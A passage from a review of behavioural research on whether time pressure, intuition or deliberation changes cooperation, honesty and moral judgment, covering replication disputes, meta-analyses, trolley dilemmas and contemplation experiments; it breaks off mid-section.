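With everyone included, time pressure made practically no difference. Results in individual laboratories ranged from −9.4 to +7.9 points, about the spread that chance would produce if the true effect were the same everywhere. According to Rand's account, the effect should be clearest among players who had never taken part in anything similar. It did not appear among the 2,000 players in that group, where those under time pressure contributed 2.2 points less.

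The choice of whom to include matters so much because only 34% of the players under time pressure answered within 10 seconds, while 92.5% of the others waited as instructed.

### How leaving out late answers can create an effect

Suppose that half of all players decide quickly and contribute 70% of their money on average, while the other half decide slowly and contribute 40%. Suppose also that a time limit changes nobody's speed or generosity. If a researcher randomly assigns players to either a time limit or a ten-second wait, both groups will contribute 55% on average. If she then excludes everyone who broke the timing rules, the time-limit group loses its slow half, and its average rises to 70%. Almost anyone can wait ten seconds, so the other group loses hardly anybody and stays at 55%. The 15-point difference looks like an effect of time pressure, but it comes entirely from comparing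 quick players with all players.

The results from the University of Copenhagen, one of the 21 laboratories, follow this pattern. The 107 hurried players there contributed 53.5% on average and the 109 who had to wait contributed 61.0%, so time pressure seemed, if anything, to make people less generous. But only 42 of the hurried players answered within the time limit. They contributed 73.3%, so the 65 who were late contributed about 41%. Excluding the late players, along with nine in the other group who answered too soon, moves the hurried group from 7.5 percentage points below the other group to 13.3 points above it.

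*The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* (2019) reports the same contrast in another public goods game. Time pressure had no detectable effect in the full sample (p = .71), but it had a significant effect when the researchers excluded people who broke the time limits (p < .001).

Analysing everyone preserves the random groups, which avoids this bias. Researchers call this an intent-to-treat analysis, a term from medical trials. But it measures the effect of telling people to hurry rather than the effect of hurrying. If few people obey, the instruction may have almost no effect even if hurrying has a large one.

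### Rand's reply

Rand (2017), in *Reflections on the Time-Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, used this drawback to argue that the result was ambiguous. If the instruction affected only the 34% who obeyed it, its effect on them could be about three times the overall figure. The upper end of the confidence interval, 1.86 points, would then correspond to a true effect of 5.45 points.

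That allows for a modest effect, but it is only about half the 10.4 points found among players who kept to the limits. To defend the larger figure, Rand has to suppose that the deadline made late players less cooperative. He suggests that an on-screen timer, which the original experiment lacked and the replication added on his advice, could have done this. Players who saw the timer reach zero may have thought that their choice no longer counted, started to reconsider, or become annoyed with the experimenter. But to cancel out a ten-point rise among the third of players who met the deadline, the late two thirds would have had to contribute about five points less than they otherwise would have. Bouwmeester and colleagues accept that something like this is possible, but point out that being late would have to make people even more deliberative than an instruction to wait and think does.

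Rand also reported two analyses that he designed after seeing the data. In one, he adjusted for traits and experiences that the laboratories had measured, such as trust in others and familiarity with economic games. The effect among punctual players did not shrink (11.8 points), which is good evidence that those traits and experiences did not produce it. However, the laboratories' shared procedure included no direct measure of how strongly each player preferred giving or keeping, which is likely to affect both their speed and their choice.

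For the other analysis, Rand compared the laboratories. If late players simply dilute the effect, leaving them out should increase it most in laboratories where the overall effect was already largest. The correlation was positive, as this predicts (0.36), but narrowly missed significance. When he instead dropped selfish players from the hurried group and generous ones from the other group, the correlation was negative (−0.56). This shows that being late is not the same as being selfish, but leaving out late players can bias the comparison even if lateness and selfishness are only loosely related.

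*Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) reports a more convincing test, with a redesigned procedure that got 90.0% of hurried players and 92.7% of delayed players to keep to the time limits. According to its subtitle, these improved tests support the social heuristics hypothesis. This is stronger evidence for Rand's view than his own reanalyses, because there were too few late players to distort the comparison much. But Tinghög and colleagues (2013) also solved the problem of late answers and found no effect.

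*Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016) argues that the usual 10-second deadline is too lenient, because players can first spend as long as they like on the instructions. The study put the time limit on the instruction screen instead, and people under this extreme pressure cooperated less. It concludes that the spontaneous reaction is selfish. But people who have to read the rules against the clock may not understand them, and someone who doesn't see why contributing helps the group has little reason to contribute.

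### Pooling the cooperation experiments

In 2016 Rand published a meta-analysis of 51 studies that tried to make people more intuitive or more deliberative, and found that intuition increased cooperation. But in the experiments that used time pressure, the increase was only 1.3 points when all participants were included, compared with 4.3 points when those who broke the time limits were excluded.

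*The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants, including those who had not followed instructions. Overall, intuition increased cooperation by 2.2 points, a significant effect. The six experiments in which some participants were told to rely on emotion rather than reason averaged an increase of about 15 points, while the time-pressure experiments averaged 0.6. Leaving out those six reduced the overall effect to 1 point, which was not significant (p = .076), and removed most of the variation in results between experiments.

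The instruction to rely on emotion may increase cooperation by suggesting kindness. If intuition in general made people cooperative, time pressure and cognitive load should have had a similar effect, but Kvarven and colleagues found no sign that they did. They also found that experiments in which more people followed the instructions did not yield larger effects, which counts against Rand's explanation of the null results.

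*Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, Rand's meta-analysis of 91 experiments (2019), is more favourable, with an overall effect of 3.1 points. Without the emotion instructions, the effect is 1.6 points and still significant. The two meta-analyses disagree less than their conclusions suggest. On a $4 stake, 1 point is 4 cents and 1.6 points is about 6 cents. A single experiment would need about 50,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect. Haste may slightly increase cooperation in these games, but the original experiments were far too small to detect an effect of that size.

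### Why a fast answer need not be an intuitive one

Even if everyone met the deadline, their choices would not necessarily reveal an instinct. Psychologists often model a choice between two options as a gradual accumulation of evidence. In a simpler game, a player either shares her money or keeps it. Her leaning starts at zero and moves at an average rate v towards the option she prefers, while random noise pushes it back and forth. She shares if her leaning reaches +a before −a, and otherwise keeps the money.

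Here v is the strength of her preference, and a is how much evidence she wants before deciding. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 over one unit of time, she chooses her preferred option with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2av)). Her average decision time is (a/v)tanh(av), where tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as av increases.

| Strength of preference (v) | Distance to each boundary (a) | Chance of choosing the preferred option | Average time |
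|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 |

The players in the top two rows use the same decision process and require the same amount of evidence. The one with the stronger preference decides in about half the time, but that does not make her more intuitive. The quickest choices will tend to be generous in a group where most strong preferences are for sharing, and selfish where most are for keeping. Bouwmeester and colleagues, citing 2015 papers by Evans and colleagues and by Krajbich and colleagues, make the related point that the bias from leaving out late players may depend on how appealing cooperation is in the task.

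A deadline can make people settle for less evidence, which the model represents as a smaller a. Like careless answering, this moves their choices closer to an even split. A player with a mild preference for sharing shares 73% of the time when unhurried and 62% of the time when a falls to 0.5. A player with an equally mild preference for keeping shares 27% of the time when unhurried and 38% when hurried. A researcher might take the first change as evidence of a selfish instinct and the second as evidence of a generous one, though neither player has such an instinct.

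We can represent a real instinct by starting the player nearer to one boundary. Suppose her reasons favour keeping the money, with a strength of 0.5, but her leaning starts a quarter of a unit towards sharing. She shares 39% of the time when the boundaries are at 1 and 65% of the time when they are at 0.5, because she then often reaches the sharing boundary before her reasons have much effect.

In this model, settling for less evidence can bring a person's choices closer to an even split, but it cannot change which option they choose more often. A reversal like this one would therefore be evidence of an instinct, but researchers would have to observe the same person choosing many times to find it. A group average is not enough, because when some people strongly prefer one option and others weakly prefer the other, the average can cross the halfway mark without any instinct. A one-round public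 goods game cannot provide this test because each player chooses only once.

### Killing one to save five

Rand's co-author Joshua Greene also proposed an influential theory about how people judge moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can pull a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people approve of pulling the switch. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people disapprove of pushing him, although this would also kill one person to save five.

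A consequentialist judgment, which psychologists often call utilitarian, weighs the outcomes and so favours saving the five in both cases. A deontological judgment rests on duties and rights, such as the man's right not to be killed. According to Greene, people react quickly against the thought of pushing someone and have to deliberate to override that reaction. If so, time pressure and mental load should make consequentialist judgments less common. These experiments do not test recognition, because participants are told who will die.

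Greene and colleagues (2008) gave 82 students dilemmas like the footbridge case and imposed mental load by having them watch for a particular digit in a stream of numbers. The load slowed consequentialist judgments but not deontological ones, which fits the theory that consequentialist judgments need more mental effort. However, the load did not make consequentialist judgments less common, and the theory's central prediction is about what people decide rather than how long they take.

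Suter and Hertwig (2011) found that people gave deontological answers more often when they answered quickly, but only in dilemmas that involved harming someone directly and left people strongly divided. In one experiment, they gave 67 students either a short or a long time to respond, and in another they told 80 students either to answer quickly or to deliberate. Each group had only about 35 to 40 people, so this is weak evidence.

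In four studies, Bago and De Neys (2019) asked people to judge each dilemma twice. People first had to answer quickly while remembering a pattern of dots, and could then take as long as they liked to answer again. In more than 70% of cases where the final answer was consequentialist, the first answer was too. If consequentialist judgments required people to correct a deontological first reaction, most of those first answers should have been deontological, so many people seem to favor saving the greater number from the start.

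People may also repeat their first answer to look consistent, which would hide some of the effect of deliberation. But that wouldn't explain why so many people's first answers, given under time pressure and load, were consequentialist. They may have deliberated quickly, since no deadline guarantees that an answer is purely intuitive.

### What 68 studies of dilemmas found

Rehren (2024) pooled 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The studies used time limits, cognitive load, ego depletion, or instructions and tasks meant to encourage one kind of thinking. A positive effect means that more deliberation went with more consequentialist judgments, as Greene's theory predicts.

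| Studies or analysis | Effect (Hedges's g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| Only dilemmas like the footbridge case | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| Studies that checked that their method worked and found that it did | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Several methods combined | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.00 |
| All studies, adjusted for apparently missing small studies | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.05 |

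The overall effect was tiny and narrowly missed significance (p = .057). If half of the people with little chance to deliberate gave consequentialist judgments, an effect of 0.06 would raise the figure to about 53% among those who deliberated more. An effect at the top of the confidence interval would raise it to about 55%.

Greene has argued that only dilemmas like the footbridge case properly test his theory, because the switch case provokes little or no immediate reaction to override. The effect was no larger in studies that used only footbridge-type dilemmas. There were also fewer small studies contradicting the theory than expected, probably because some were never published.

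The effect was significant in the studies with a successful check, which is the best result for the theory. But it did not differ significantly from the effect in studies without a check, and the most common check only compared how long people took to answer. In studies that combined several methods, which should have changed people's thinking most, the effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

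The dilemmas themselves could be at fault, because someone who approves of pushing the man may care deeply about the five or may just not mind killing. To separate these explanations, some researchers add dilemmas in which the harmful act does more damage than it prevents, so that both consequentialist and deontological reasoning count against it. If a woman rejects the harmful act in 90% of these and in 50% of the ordinary dilemmas, the difference of 0.4 estimates how much her judgments depend on outcomes. Outcomes don't decide the other 60% of cases. She rejects harm in five-sixths of those, so 0.83 estimates how strongly she objects to harm as such.

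Results from this method, called process dissociation, did not support the theory either. In 12 studies with 2,577 people, more deliberation was associated with a slightly greater reliance on outcomes (g = 0.11), but again the effect was not significant (p = .079).

What people think about may matter more to their moral judgments than how long they think. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes three experiments by Ng, Luke and Gawronski with 165, 249 and 503 participants. In all three, participants who had to think of reasons for their answers paid more attention to moral norms, such as rules against lying and duties to help people in need, than those who had to rely on their intuitions. They paid more attention to consequences in only one experiment. The time they spent did not explain their greater attention to norms, and a third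 group, who reflected on their intuitions, showed no similar increase.

These results are evidence against any simple link between deliberation and consequentialism. However, the researchers did not control which reasons people thought of. Asking people for reasons may bring familiar moral rules to mind because those rules are easy to state, and a different request might have led people to count lives instead.

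### Which choice is the better one

Even if larger experiments established that hurried people contribute more in a public goods game, this would show that haste makes them more ethical only if contributing is the right thing to do. It may be, because each dollar a player contributes costs her 50 cents and gives the other three players a total of $1.50. But the money was a gift from the experimenter, and keeping it breaks no promise and takes nothing the others already had, so someone could reasonably regard contributing as generous but optional. Cooperation can also be wrong when it harms outsiders, as when companies stick to an agreement to fix prices at their customers' expense.

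A player may contribute all her money because she mistakenly thinks it will make her richer, not because she is generous. In the 21 laboratories, 36% of players wrongly answered at least one of two questions about which contribution would earn the most for themselves or for the group.

Whether deliberation improves responses to the moral dilemmas depends on which moral theory is right. If deliberation did make people more willing to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, a consequentialist would consider that an improvement, but someone who thinks it wrong to use a person this way would think deliberation had made people more willing to commit a wrongful killing.

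Greene (2014) has tried to settle the matter without assuming consequentialism. He argues that automatic reactions are reliable only where evolution, culture or personal experience has had a chance to shape them, so we should trust them less when a problem is unfamiliar. This is a good reason to examine a quick reaction, but it doesn't show that the reaction is mistaken. For example, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting the visitor's organs. The surgeon has probably never considered doing this and would refuse at once, but few people believe that he would give a better answer if he thought longer.

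## How deliberation can make choices worse

A surgeon who would immediately refuse to kill a visitor for his organs might, given an afternoon to deliberate, think of an argument for doing it. In a milder case, a manager decides on Monday to warn customers about a faulty heater, and by Thursday she has thought of four reasons to wait. She may have discovered something important, but she may also have found an excuse, started treating a safety question as one about costs, or let lesser considerations distract her from the danger.

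### Finding an excuse

The review *Self-serving justifications* deals with people who knowingly bend ethical rules, mostly to benefit themselves or their group. People who do wrong without noticing it, by contrast, don't need an excuse beforehand.

Shalvi, Dana and colleagues (2011), in *Justified ethicality*, found that even a flimsy excuse can lead people to lie more. In the die-under-cup task, they let some people roll three times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, although only the first roll counted. These people's reports resembled the highest of three rolls. People who could see only one roll lied less.

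The extra rolls make no moral difference, because someone who rolls a 2 and reports a 6 tells the same lie whether or not a 6 comes up later. But if a 6 does come up, he can tell himself it might easily have come first. Shalvi and colleagues also found that people considered a lie less unethical when the liar had seen the reported number on a later roll.

Thoughts about what might have happened are convenient excuses. Effron et al. (2024) point out in *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency* that imagining an alternative takes less work than collecting facts, and that nobody can rerun history to prove the alternative wrong.

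People can also use a vague rule as an excuse. Bassarak et al. (2017) describe someone who tells a tax calculator that she lives 19.5 km from work, then sees that a colleague who rounded up to 20 km got a larger refund. If the instructions don't mention rounding, she can persuade herself that 20 km is a fair answer. One way to check her reasoning is to ask whether she would also round up if it cost her money.

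These cases show that having an excuse makes lying easier, but they don't show that people need time to find one, because the extra rolls gave them the excuse. In the three-roll experiments on time pressure by Shalvi's and Cheng's teams, people with more time did not lie more. A better test would use an excuse that takes some effort to think of, and vary how long people have to find it.

### Treating a moral question as a calculation

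In a passage quoted by Social Science Space (2013), Chen-Bo Zhong wrote that most theories of ethical decision-making in organisations treat it as conscious and deliberate. Zhong suspected that conscious deliberation can overpower the guilt that restrains people from lying.

*The Ethical Dangers of Deliberative Decision Making* (2011) reports three experiments. In the first, solving maths problems beforehand made people more likely to deceive another player for money. In the second, describing the choice as a decision rather than an intuitive reaction had the same effect. In the third, people who thought systematically about donating to a charity were less generous than those who went by their feelings.

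A blog post, *Ethical Dangers of Deliberative Decision Making* (2023), reports that 68.2% of people in a deliberative mindset were willing to lie, compared with 36.4% of those thinking intuitively. These percentages match 15 and 8 people out of 22. If the groups were that small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 4 to 60 percentage points. Comparing these two groups also cannot show whether deliberation increased lying or the encouragement to be intuitive reduced it.

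Wang, Zhong and Murnighan (2014), in *The social and ethical consequences of a calculative mindset*, tested whether doing calculations makes people overlook the social and moral consequences of their next decision. Roberto (2014), in *Does Thinking Quantitatively Cause Us to be More Selfish, More Unethical?*, describes one comparison in which some participants read a tutorial on net present value, a method for working out what future money is worth today, while the others read a historical text about industry.

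Participants then made a decision that seemed unrelated to the reading. Some played the Dictator Game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other must accept what is left. Others played a modified Ultimatum Game. In the standard version, one person proposes a split and the other can reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Across four experiments, people who had done a calculative task were more selfish in the Dictator Game and behaved less ethically in the modified Ultimatum Game.

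In a fifth experiment, the researchers tested whether calculation makes people more selfish by dulling emotion and encouraging them to judge by outcomes. They also showed some participants family photographs to try to counteract the effect. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Number Crunching May Make People More Selfish*, people who had done calculations still kept more money than the control group, and the photographs reduced selfishness only slightly, a difference that was not statistically significant.

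These participants are unlikely to have overlooked the other person altogether, because the only decision in the Dictator Game is how much that person gets. They may have noticed but cared less, or the tutorial may have suggested that this was a business exercise in which keeping the money was normal. The effects of brief tasks meant to put people in a certain frame of mind have also often failed to replicate in other areas of psychology.

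An older experiment gives more direct evidence of reframing, because the researchers asked people how they saw their choice. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) had participants play manufacturers who had agreed to limit pollution. A small risk of a small fine made participants less likely to keep the agreement and more likely to describe the choice as a business decision than an ethical one. The fine gave them a penalty to compare with the cost of compliance, whereas many of those who faced no fine had thought about whether they should keep their word.

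### Very simple and very complex reasoning

Celia Moore and Ann Tenbrunsel (2014) questioned the advice that people should simply think more about moral choices. In three studies with two different moral decisions, they measured and manipulated cognitive complexity, roughly how many perspectives a person distinguishes and how far she connects them. Moderately complex reasoning led to the most moral choices, while very simple and very complex reasoning both led to worse ones.

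With very simple reasoning, the manager with the faulty heaters might decide against a recall because it is expensive. With moderately complex reasoning, she would weigh the expense against the risk of a fire and the customers' right to know about it. With very complex reasoning, she might also consider the share price, the jobs at her supplier, the chance that a warning would cause panic, and what competitors have done in similar cases. Each of these considerations is reasonable, but together they can lead her to treat a serious risk of fire as just one item on a long list.

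Wanting to make a selfish choice can also lead people to reason in more complex ways, because they have more to justify. Moore and Tenbrunsel's manipulation makes this less of a concern, but the need for justification probably accounts for some of the complexity that people show outside experiments. Çağlar and Lufityanto (2025), in *Sharpening the relationship between cognitive complexity and moral choice*, studied 195 people and found that those who made relatively selfish decisions justified them in more complex ways. Some gave many reasons from a single point of view, while others adopted whichever points of view suited their interests.

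Çağlar and Lufityanto found that complex reasoning helped in one case, when it moved a person from a single point of view to several. People seldom made this move on their own while deciding, but they could be prompted to. So the manager should worry if every new reason supports what she already wanted to do, but not just because she has many reasons.

### When a good person does not deliberate

Some philosophers think that deliberating can itself be a moral failing. Bernard Williams discussed a man who can rescue only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams said that if the man saves her because she is his wife and because it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, he has had "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the thought of her would be enough to motivate him.

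Williams didn't deny that the man may save his wife, but he objected to the idea that a loving person must first check whether an impartial principle permits it. He also thought that some situations lie beyond such justifications.

Virtue ethicists, who start from what a good person is like rather than from rules or outcomes, extend the point to honesty and kindness. John McDowell (1979) argued that the way a virtuous person sees a situation keeps some considerations from counting as reasons at all, which he called silencing. An honest cashier who finds a customer's wallet sees the cash inside as no reason to keep it, so she has nothing to weigh against the owner's loss. Someone who feels tempted and resists also does the right thing, but in the Aristotelian tradition she has self-control rather than full virtue.

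This resembles Greene and Paxton's "Grace" hypothesis, and the honest participants in their scanner were indeed no slower when they had a chance to cheat. But we can't tell from response times what people saw as a reason. A person may also answer quickly because she is bored or because the sum is too small to tempt her.

A common reply is that love and duty need not compete as Williams imagined. Barbara Herman (1981) argued that a commitment to morality can work in the background. The man acts out of love but would stop if the act were wrong, for instance if he could save his wife only by pushing someone else under the water. He can have this commitment without thinking about permissibility during the rescue.

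A more practical objection is that not considering an option can look the same as failing to see it, and untrained perception often reflects prejudice. The officers who beat Michael Cox in Boston had mistaken him, a black colleague in plain clothes, for a suspect. An interviewer may feel at once that an applicant "doesn't fit" and never consider that she is reacting to his accent. To her, the feeling may seem as direct as the honest cashier's.

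Reflection can correct such a reaction and change later ones. *Sensitive to Reasons* (Cecchini, 2022) takes a neo-Aristotelian approach to moral intuition and compares educating it to acquiring a skill. The interviewer might compare her notes on several applicants, realise that she has been marking down applicants with one accent, and gradually stop hearing it as a fault. On this view, a good person can act without deliberating because earlier deliberation has trained her intuitions.

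Skills need feedback, though. A chess player soon learns that a move was bad, but the interviewer never sees how the people she rejected would have done. Years of experience may only make her more confident in a biased impression. The case for trusting trained perception is therefore strongest where people can find out about their mistakes, which is hard when those harmed are out of sight.

### How fast and slow deciders look to others

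Williams's example is persuasive partly because we learn something about the man from his hesitation. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2013) tested this with stories about two men who each found a wallet full of cash, one of whom decided quickly what to do and the other only after long thought. Participants thought better of the quick man's character than the slow man's when both returned the money, and worse of it when both kept the money. They assumed that the quick man had been more certain and had less mixed motives.

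Jillian Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) found that people act as if they know this. In one experiment, participants could check the cost of helping someone before deciding whether to do it. In another, the researchers recorded how long participants considered the cost. People were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they made the decision. Observers trusted these helpers more, and the helpers were also more trustworthy in a later game with money.

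Helping without checking what it would require can become a weaker sign of reliability when people imitate it. Suppose that half of all people are reliable, and that 80% of reliable people and 30% of unreliable people help without checking what they would have to give up. Someone who helps without checking then has a 73% chance of being reliable. If unreliable people learn how good this looks and 70% of them do it, the chance falls to 53%, close to the 50% chance for a person picked at random.

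Even if the speed of a decision perfectly revealed a person's motives, it would not show whether the choice was right. A friend who agrees to help before hearing what you need is loyal, but may have agreed to something wrong, such as hiding evidence. A doctor who takes a day to decide whether to break a patient's confidence may seem less principled than one who decides on the spot, yet be more likely to get a hard case right. In Critcher and colleagues' stories, the man who decided slowly to return the wallet helped its owner as much as the man who decided quickly.

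*Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments in which people considered slow, deliberate thinkers more intelligent and reliable even when fast thinkers were just as accurate. In five preregistered experiments for *Deciding to be authentic*, Oktar and Lombrozo found that people recommend intuition for some decisions and deliberation for others. They argue that people favour intuition where being true to oneself matters. Few people would laugh at a written list of reasons for and against a pension, but many modern readers find Charles Darwin's similar list about marriage comical.

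### What people think about

Warner, Fortin and Melkonian (2022), in *When Are We More Ethical?*, reviewed research on why deliberation sometimes improves choices and sometimes worsens them. They found that psychological, situational, social and physiological factors can make both intuitive and deliberative decisions more or less ethical. The evidence comes from a narrow range of countries, with 107 studies attributed to the United States and 29 to Western Europe.

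The effect of deliberation seems to depend partly on what people think about. In *Don't just trust your gut*, Arkan Tunç, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) distinguish normative deliberation, in which people consider or apply an ethical standard, from other effortful thinking. In six experiments, they tested the effects of solving maths and word problems, and of thinking about ethical obligations, the interests of people affected by a decision, or a company's ethics framework. They measured judgments, intentions and behaviour. Normative deliberation improved ethical decision-making, and no kind of deliberation made it worse.

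This conflicts with the work of Zhong and of Wang and colleagues, in which calculation made people more selfish or deceptive. Six experiments that found no visible harm are good reason to doubt that doing a few sums generally makes people behave worse. They don't rule out a small effect, or a larger one when people calculate something about the decision itself, such as how the cost of a recall compares with the likely fines.

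Rutgers Business School's *Faculty Research* reports that simple, practical tools improved decisions and behaviour in two experiments, and that the researchers modelled one of these tools on the code of conduct of Merck, a drug company. Danielle Warren, one of the researchers, recommends that employees check their gut reactions against ethical standards rather than ignore those reactions.

Other evidence suggests that the content of deliberation matters. In experiments described by Kara-Yakoubian, thinking of reasons drew people's attention to moral norms. Smith, Soderberg and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of Mind Perception and Moral Reasoning in Ethical Decision-Making*, analysed business students' discussions of dilemmas. Students explored consequences, admitted to being torn, looked for alternatives and searched for a moral compass, and these habits were linked to how they imagined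 other people's thoughts and feelings.

In a follow-up experiment with 378 people, such elements of reasoning were also linked to the final choice in a business dilemma. But the researchers excluded 31% of people in one group for not following instructions, and as few as 1.8% in another. Uneven exclusions can make groups differ even if the prompts had no effect, as with the late answers in the cooperation experiments.

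Thinking about obligations and the people affected therefore seems more likely to help than thinking for longer. However, prompting people to consider their obligations also alerts them to the ethical issue, so some of the benefit may come from recognising the issue rather than deliberating about it. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving all participants the same reminder but letting only half of them think about it before choosing. A nurse who hasn't realised that her colleague's readings are false may gain more from being asked "How were these readings taken?" than from an hour of reflection.

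## Contemplation, mindfulness and enforced pauses

Advice to stop and think usually combines extra time with a reminder that the choice deserves thought. The best-known experiment on contemplation gave participants both and found a large gain in honesty, but experiments that gave them only time have found much smaller gains.

### Three minutes before a lie

Gunia, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Contemplation and Conversation*, tempted 146 undergraduates to lie to a partner. Each student saw two ways to divide $15. Option A gave the student $10 and the partner $5, and Option B reversed these amounts. The fictitious partner would supposedly choose an option after reading a message from the student. The truthful message said that Option B would earn the partner more, and the lie said that Option A would.

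Some students had 30 seconds to send a message. Others first spent three minutes on a screen with the instruction "please think very carefully about which message to send." The rest exchanged an email with a supposed stranger who faced the same decision. The stranger guessed either that most people would be honest, that most would try to make the most money, or that most would find it hard to decide.

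| What happened before the choice | Students who told the truth | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate choice | 19 of 34 | 56% |
| Three minutes of contemplation | 26 of 30 | 87% |
| Email favouring honesty | 20 of 25 | 80% |
| Email favouring self-interest | 14 of 28 | 50% |
| Neutral email | 20 of 29 | 69% |

Contemplation raised honesty by 31 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 10 to 51). Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but the true effect could be a third of that size. The effect of the emails is harder to interpret, because students who received the honest email clearly chose differently from those who received the self-interested one, but neither group differed significantly from students who received the neutral email.

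In an article for the Kellogg School of Management, Trang reports that the odds of telling the truth were 4.5 times higher after contemplation or a conversation about the choice. This figure compares the contemplation and honest-email groups combined (46 of 55 told the truth) with the immediate-choice and self-interested-email groups combined (33 of 62). The share of truth-tellers rose less than the odds, from 53% to 84%, or about 1.6 times. The comparison excludes the neutral-email group, and part of the difference comes from students whom the self-interested email may have pushed towards lying.

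### Did the time or the instruction matter?

The contemplation group had more time than the immediate-choice group, but it was also told to think carefully. Hurry probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because 30 seconds is plenty to choose between two short messages. The review *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) even describes the comparison group as having no time constraint.

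The instruction to think very carefully did not mention right and wrong, but it suggested that there was a right choice, and some students may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. In an interview with the business news service SmartBrief, Gunia and his co-authors said embarrassment was an unlikely explanation, because students knew they would never meet their partner and that the experimenter would not learn whether they had lied. They also acknowledged that their data could not establish what the students were thinking.

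Students who told the truth described the situation as a moral one, and students who lied described it as a matter of self-interest. Contemplation may therefore have changed how they saw the choice. But people can also describe a choice in whatever terms make it look reasonable. The researchers told SmartBrief that almost all of the explanations supported what people had done.

Some students may have told the truth for selfish reasons. A student who expects the partner to distrust the message can truthfully say that Option B is better, hoping that the partner will pick Option A. The economist Matthias Sutter showed in 2009 that some players in similar games did this. Three minutes would give a student time to think of this strategy, so a true message is not perfect evidence that the student meant to be honest.

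### A night to sleep on it

*Allowing for reflection time does not change behavior in dictator and cheating games* (Andersen, Gneezy, Kajackaite and Marx, 2018) compared people who decided at once with people who decided a day later, after sleeping on it, according to *Risk-taking for others* (2022). The extra day changed neither how much people gave away in a Dictator Game nor how much they cheated.

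Several differences could explain why a day did less than three minutes:

- Gunia's students spent their three minutes looking at an instruction to think about the message. A person with a day to decide may settle the matter in the first minute and think about dinner for the rest.
- The lie in Gunia's game required students to deceive a particular person. A dictator who keeps the money deceives nobody, and in many cheating tasks the only loser is the research budget.
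- Gunia's students also had to predict how the partner would react, whereas the other person in a Dictator Game has no decision to make.
- Only 64 students took part in the comparison between contemplation and immediate choice, so luck may have exaggerated the effect, as it may have in the first die-roll experiments.

To find out which difference matters, researchers would have to keep the same choice and vary only the time or the prompt.

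*Risk-taking for others* reports an experiment in which 412 students in Pisa chose between two gambles on the roll of a die. The fair gamble gave the chooser €6 for certain and another student a five-in-six chance of €6. The unfair gamble added a one-in-six chance of an extra €10 for the chooser but cut the other student's chance of €6 to one in six. On average, the unfair gamble gave the chooser €1.67 more and the other student €4 less than the fair one.

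All participants had four minutes to read the instructions and ask questions. Some then chose at once, some thought alone in silence for four more minutes, and others spent that time discussing the consequences for both players. Half of those who chose at once made the unfair choice, compared with 36% after silent thought and 26% after discussion.

Silent thought had no statistically clear effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from 33 points fewer unfair choices to 4 points more, so the result is consistent with a large benefit, a small one or none. The evidence that discussion helped is much stronger. Discussion reduced unfair choices by 24 points compared with choosing at once (12 to 35). It also made students expect more fairness from others, while silent thought barely changed their expectations. Students may have behaved better after discussion because they learned that their neighbours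 disapproved of the unfair gamble, which they could not have learned by thinking alone.

### Waiting compared with giving a reason

In *Delaying and Motivating Decisions in the (Bully) Dictator Game*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2024) tested waiting separately from writing a reason, in a preregistered online experiment with 1,022 people in the United States. Some participants divided 60 cents at their own pace, some had to wait 40 seconds before they could move any money, and some had to use those 40 seconds to write a reason for their choice.

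In the standard game, the dictator started with all 60 cents. In the "bully" version, each player started with 30 cents, so dictators who wanted more had to take it from the other player.

| Condition | Average kept, standard game | Average kept, bully game |
|---|---|---|
| Own pace | 36.1 cents | 34.5 cents |
| Wait 40 seconds | 35.3 cents | 33.3 cents |
| Wait and write a reason | 33.6 cents | 30.8 cents |

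Waiting alone made no significant difference in either game. Dictators who waited kept about as much money as those who decided at their own pace, although they said they had reflected more. In the bully game, dictators who wrote a reason kept 3.7 cents less than those who decided at their own pace (p = .008), and ended up close to an even split.

Writing a reason reduced what dictators kept by 2.5 cents in the standard game, which was not a significant effect, and by 3.7 cents in the bully game. The difference of about a cent between the games is well within chance, so these results do not show that writing a reason works only when people would have to take something from someone else. In a regression that combined both games, writing a reason also reduced what dictators kept.

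The people who wrote reasons also spent somewhat longer on the task than those who merely waited, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of time and prompting. But 40 seconds of waiting had so little effect that a few more seconds can hardly explain the result. The result also fits the finding by Arkan Tunç and colleagues that thinking about obligations improved decisions while solving maths problems did not.

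A moral prompt may work without an enforced wait. Notre Dame's *One simple question can nudge others toward ethical behavior* describes research in which Capraro and colleagues asked people a moral question, and presents such questions as a cheap alternative to lengthy ethics training.

### Questions in company codes of conduct

Many large companies already give their employees prompts of this kind. In *Organizational Ethics in Action*, Wagner, Baader and colleagues (2025) collected 727 "contemplation questions", short prompts meant to make employees reflect on an ethical problem. They found such questions at no less than 59% of the 200 largest companies in the S&P index and 35% of the Fortune Global 200.

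Baader, Egorov and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Effects of Ethical Decision Aids in Organizations*, tested whether questions used as ethical decision aids work. In two preregistered experiments, people made decisions in workplace stories and had money at stake. One question was whether the company's reputation would suffer if the decision became public.

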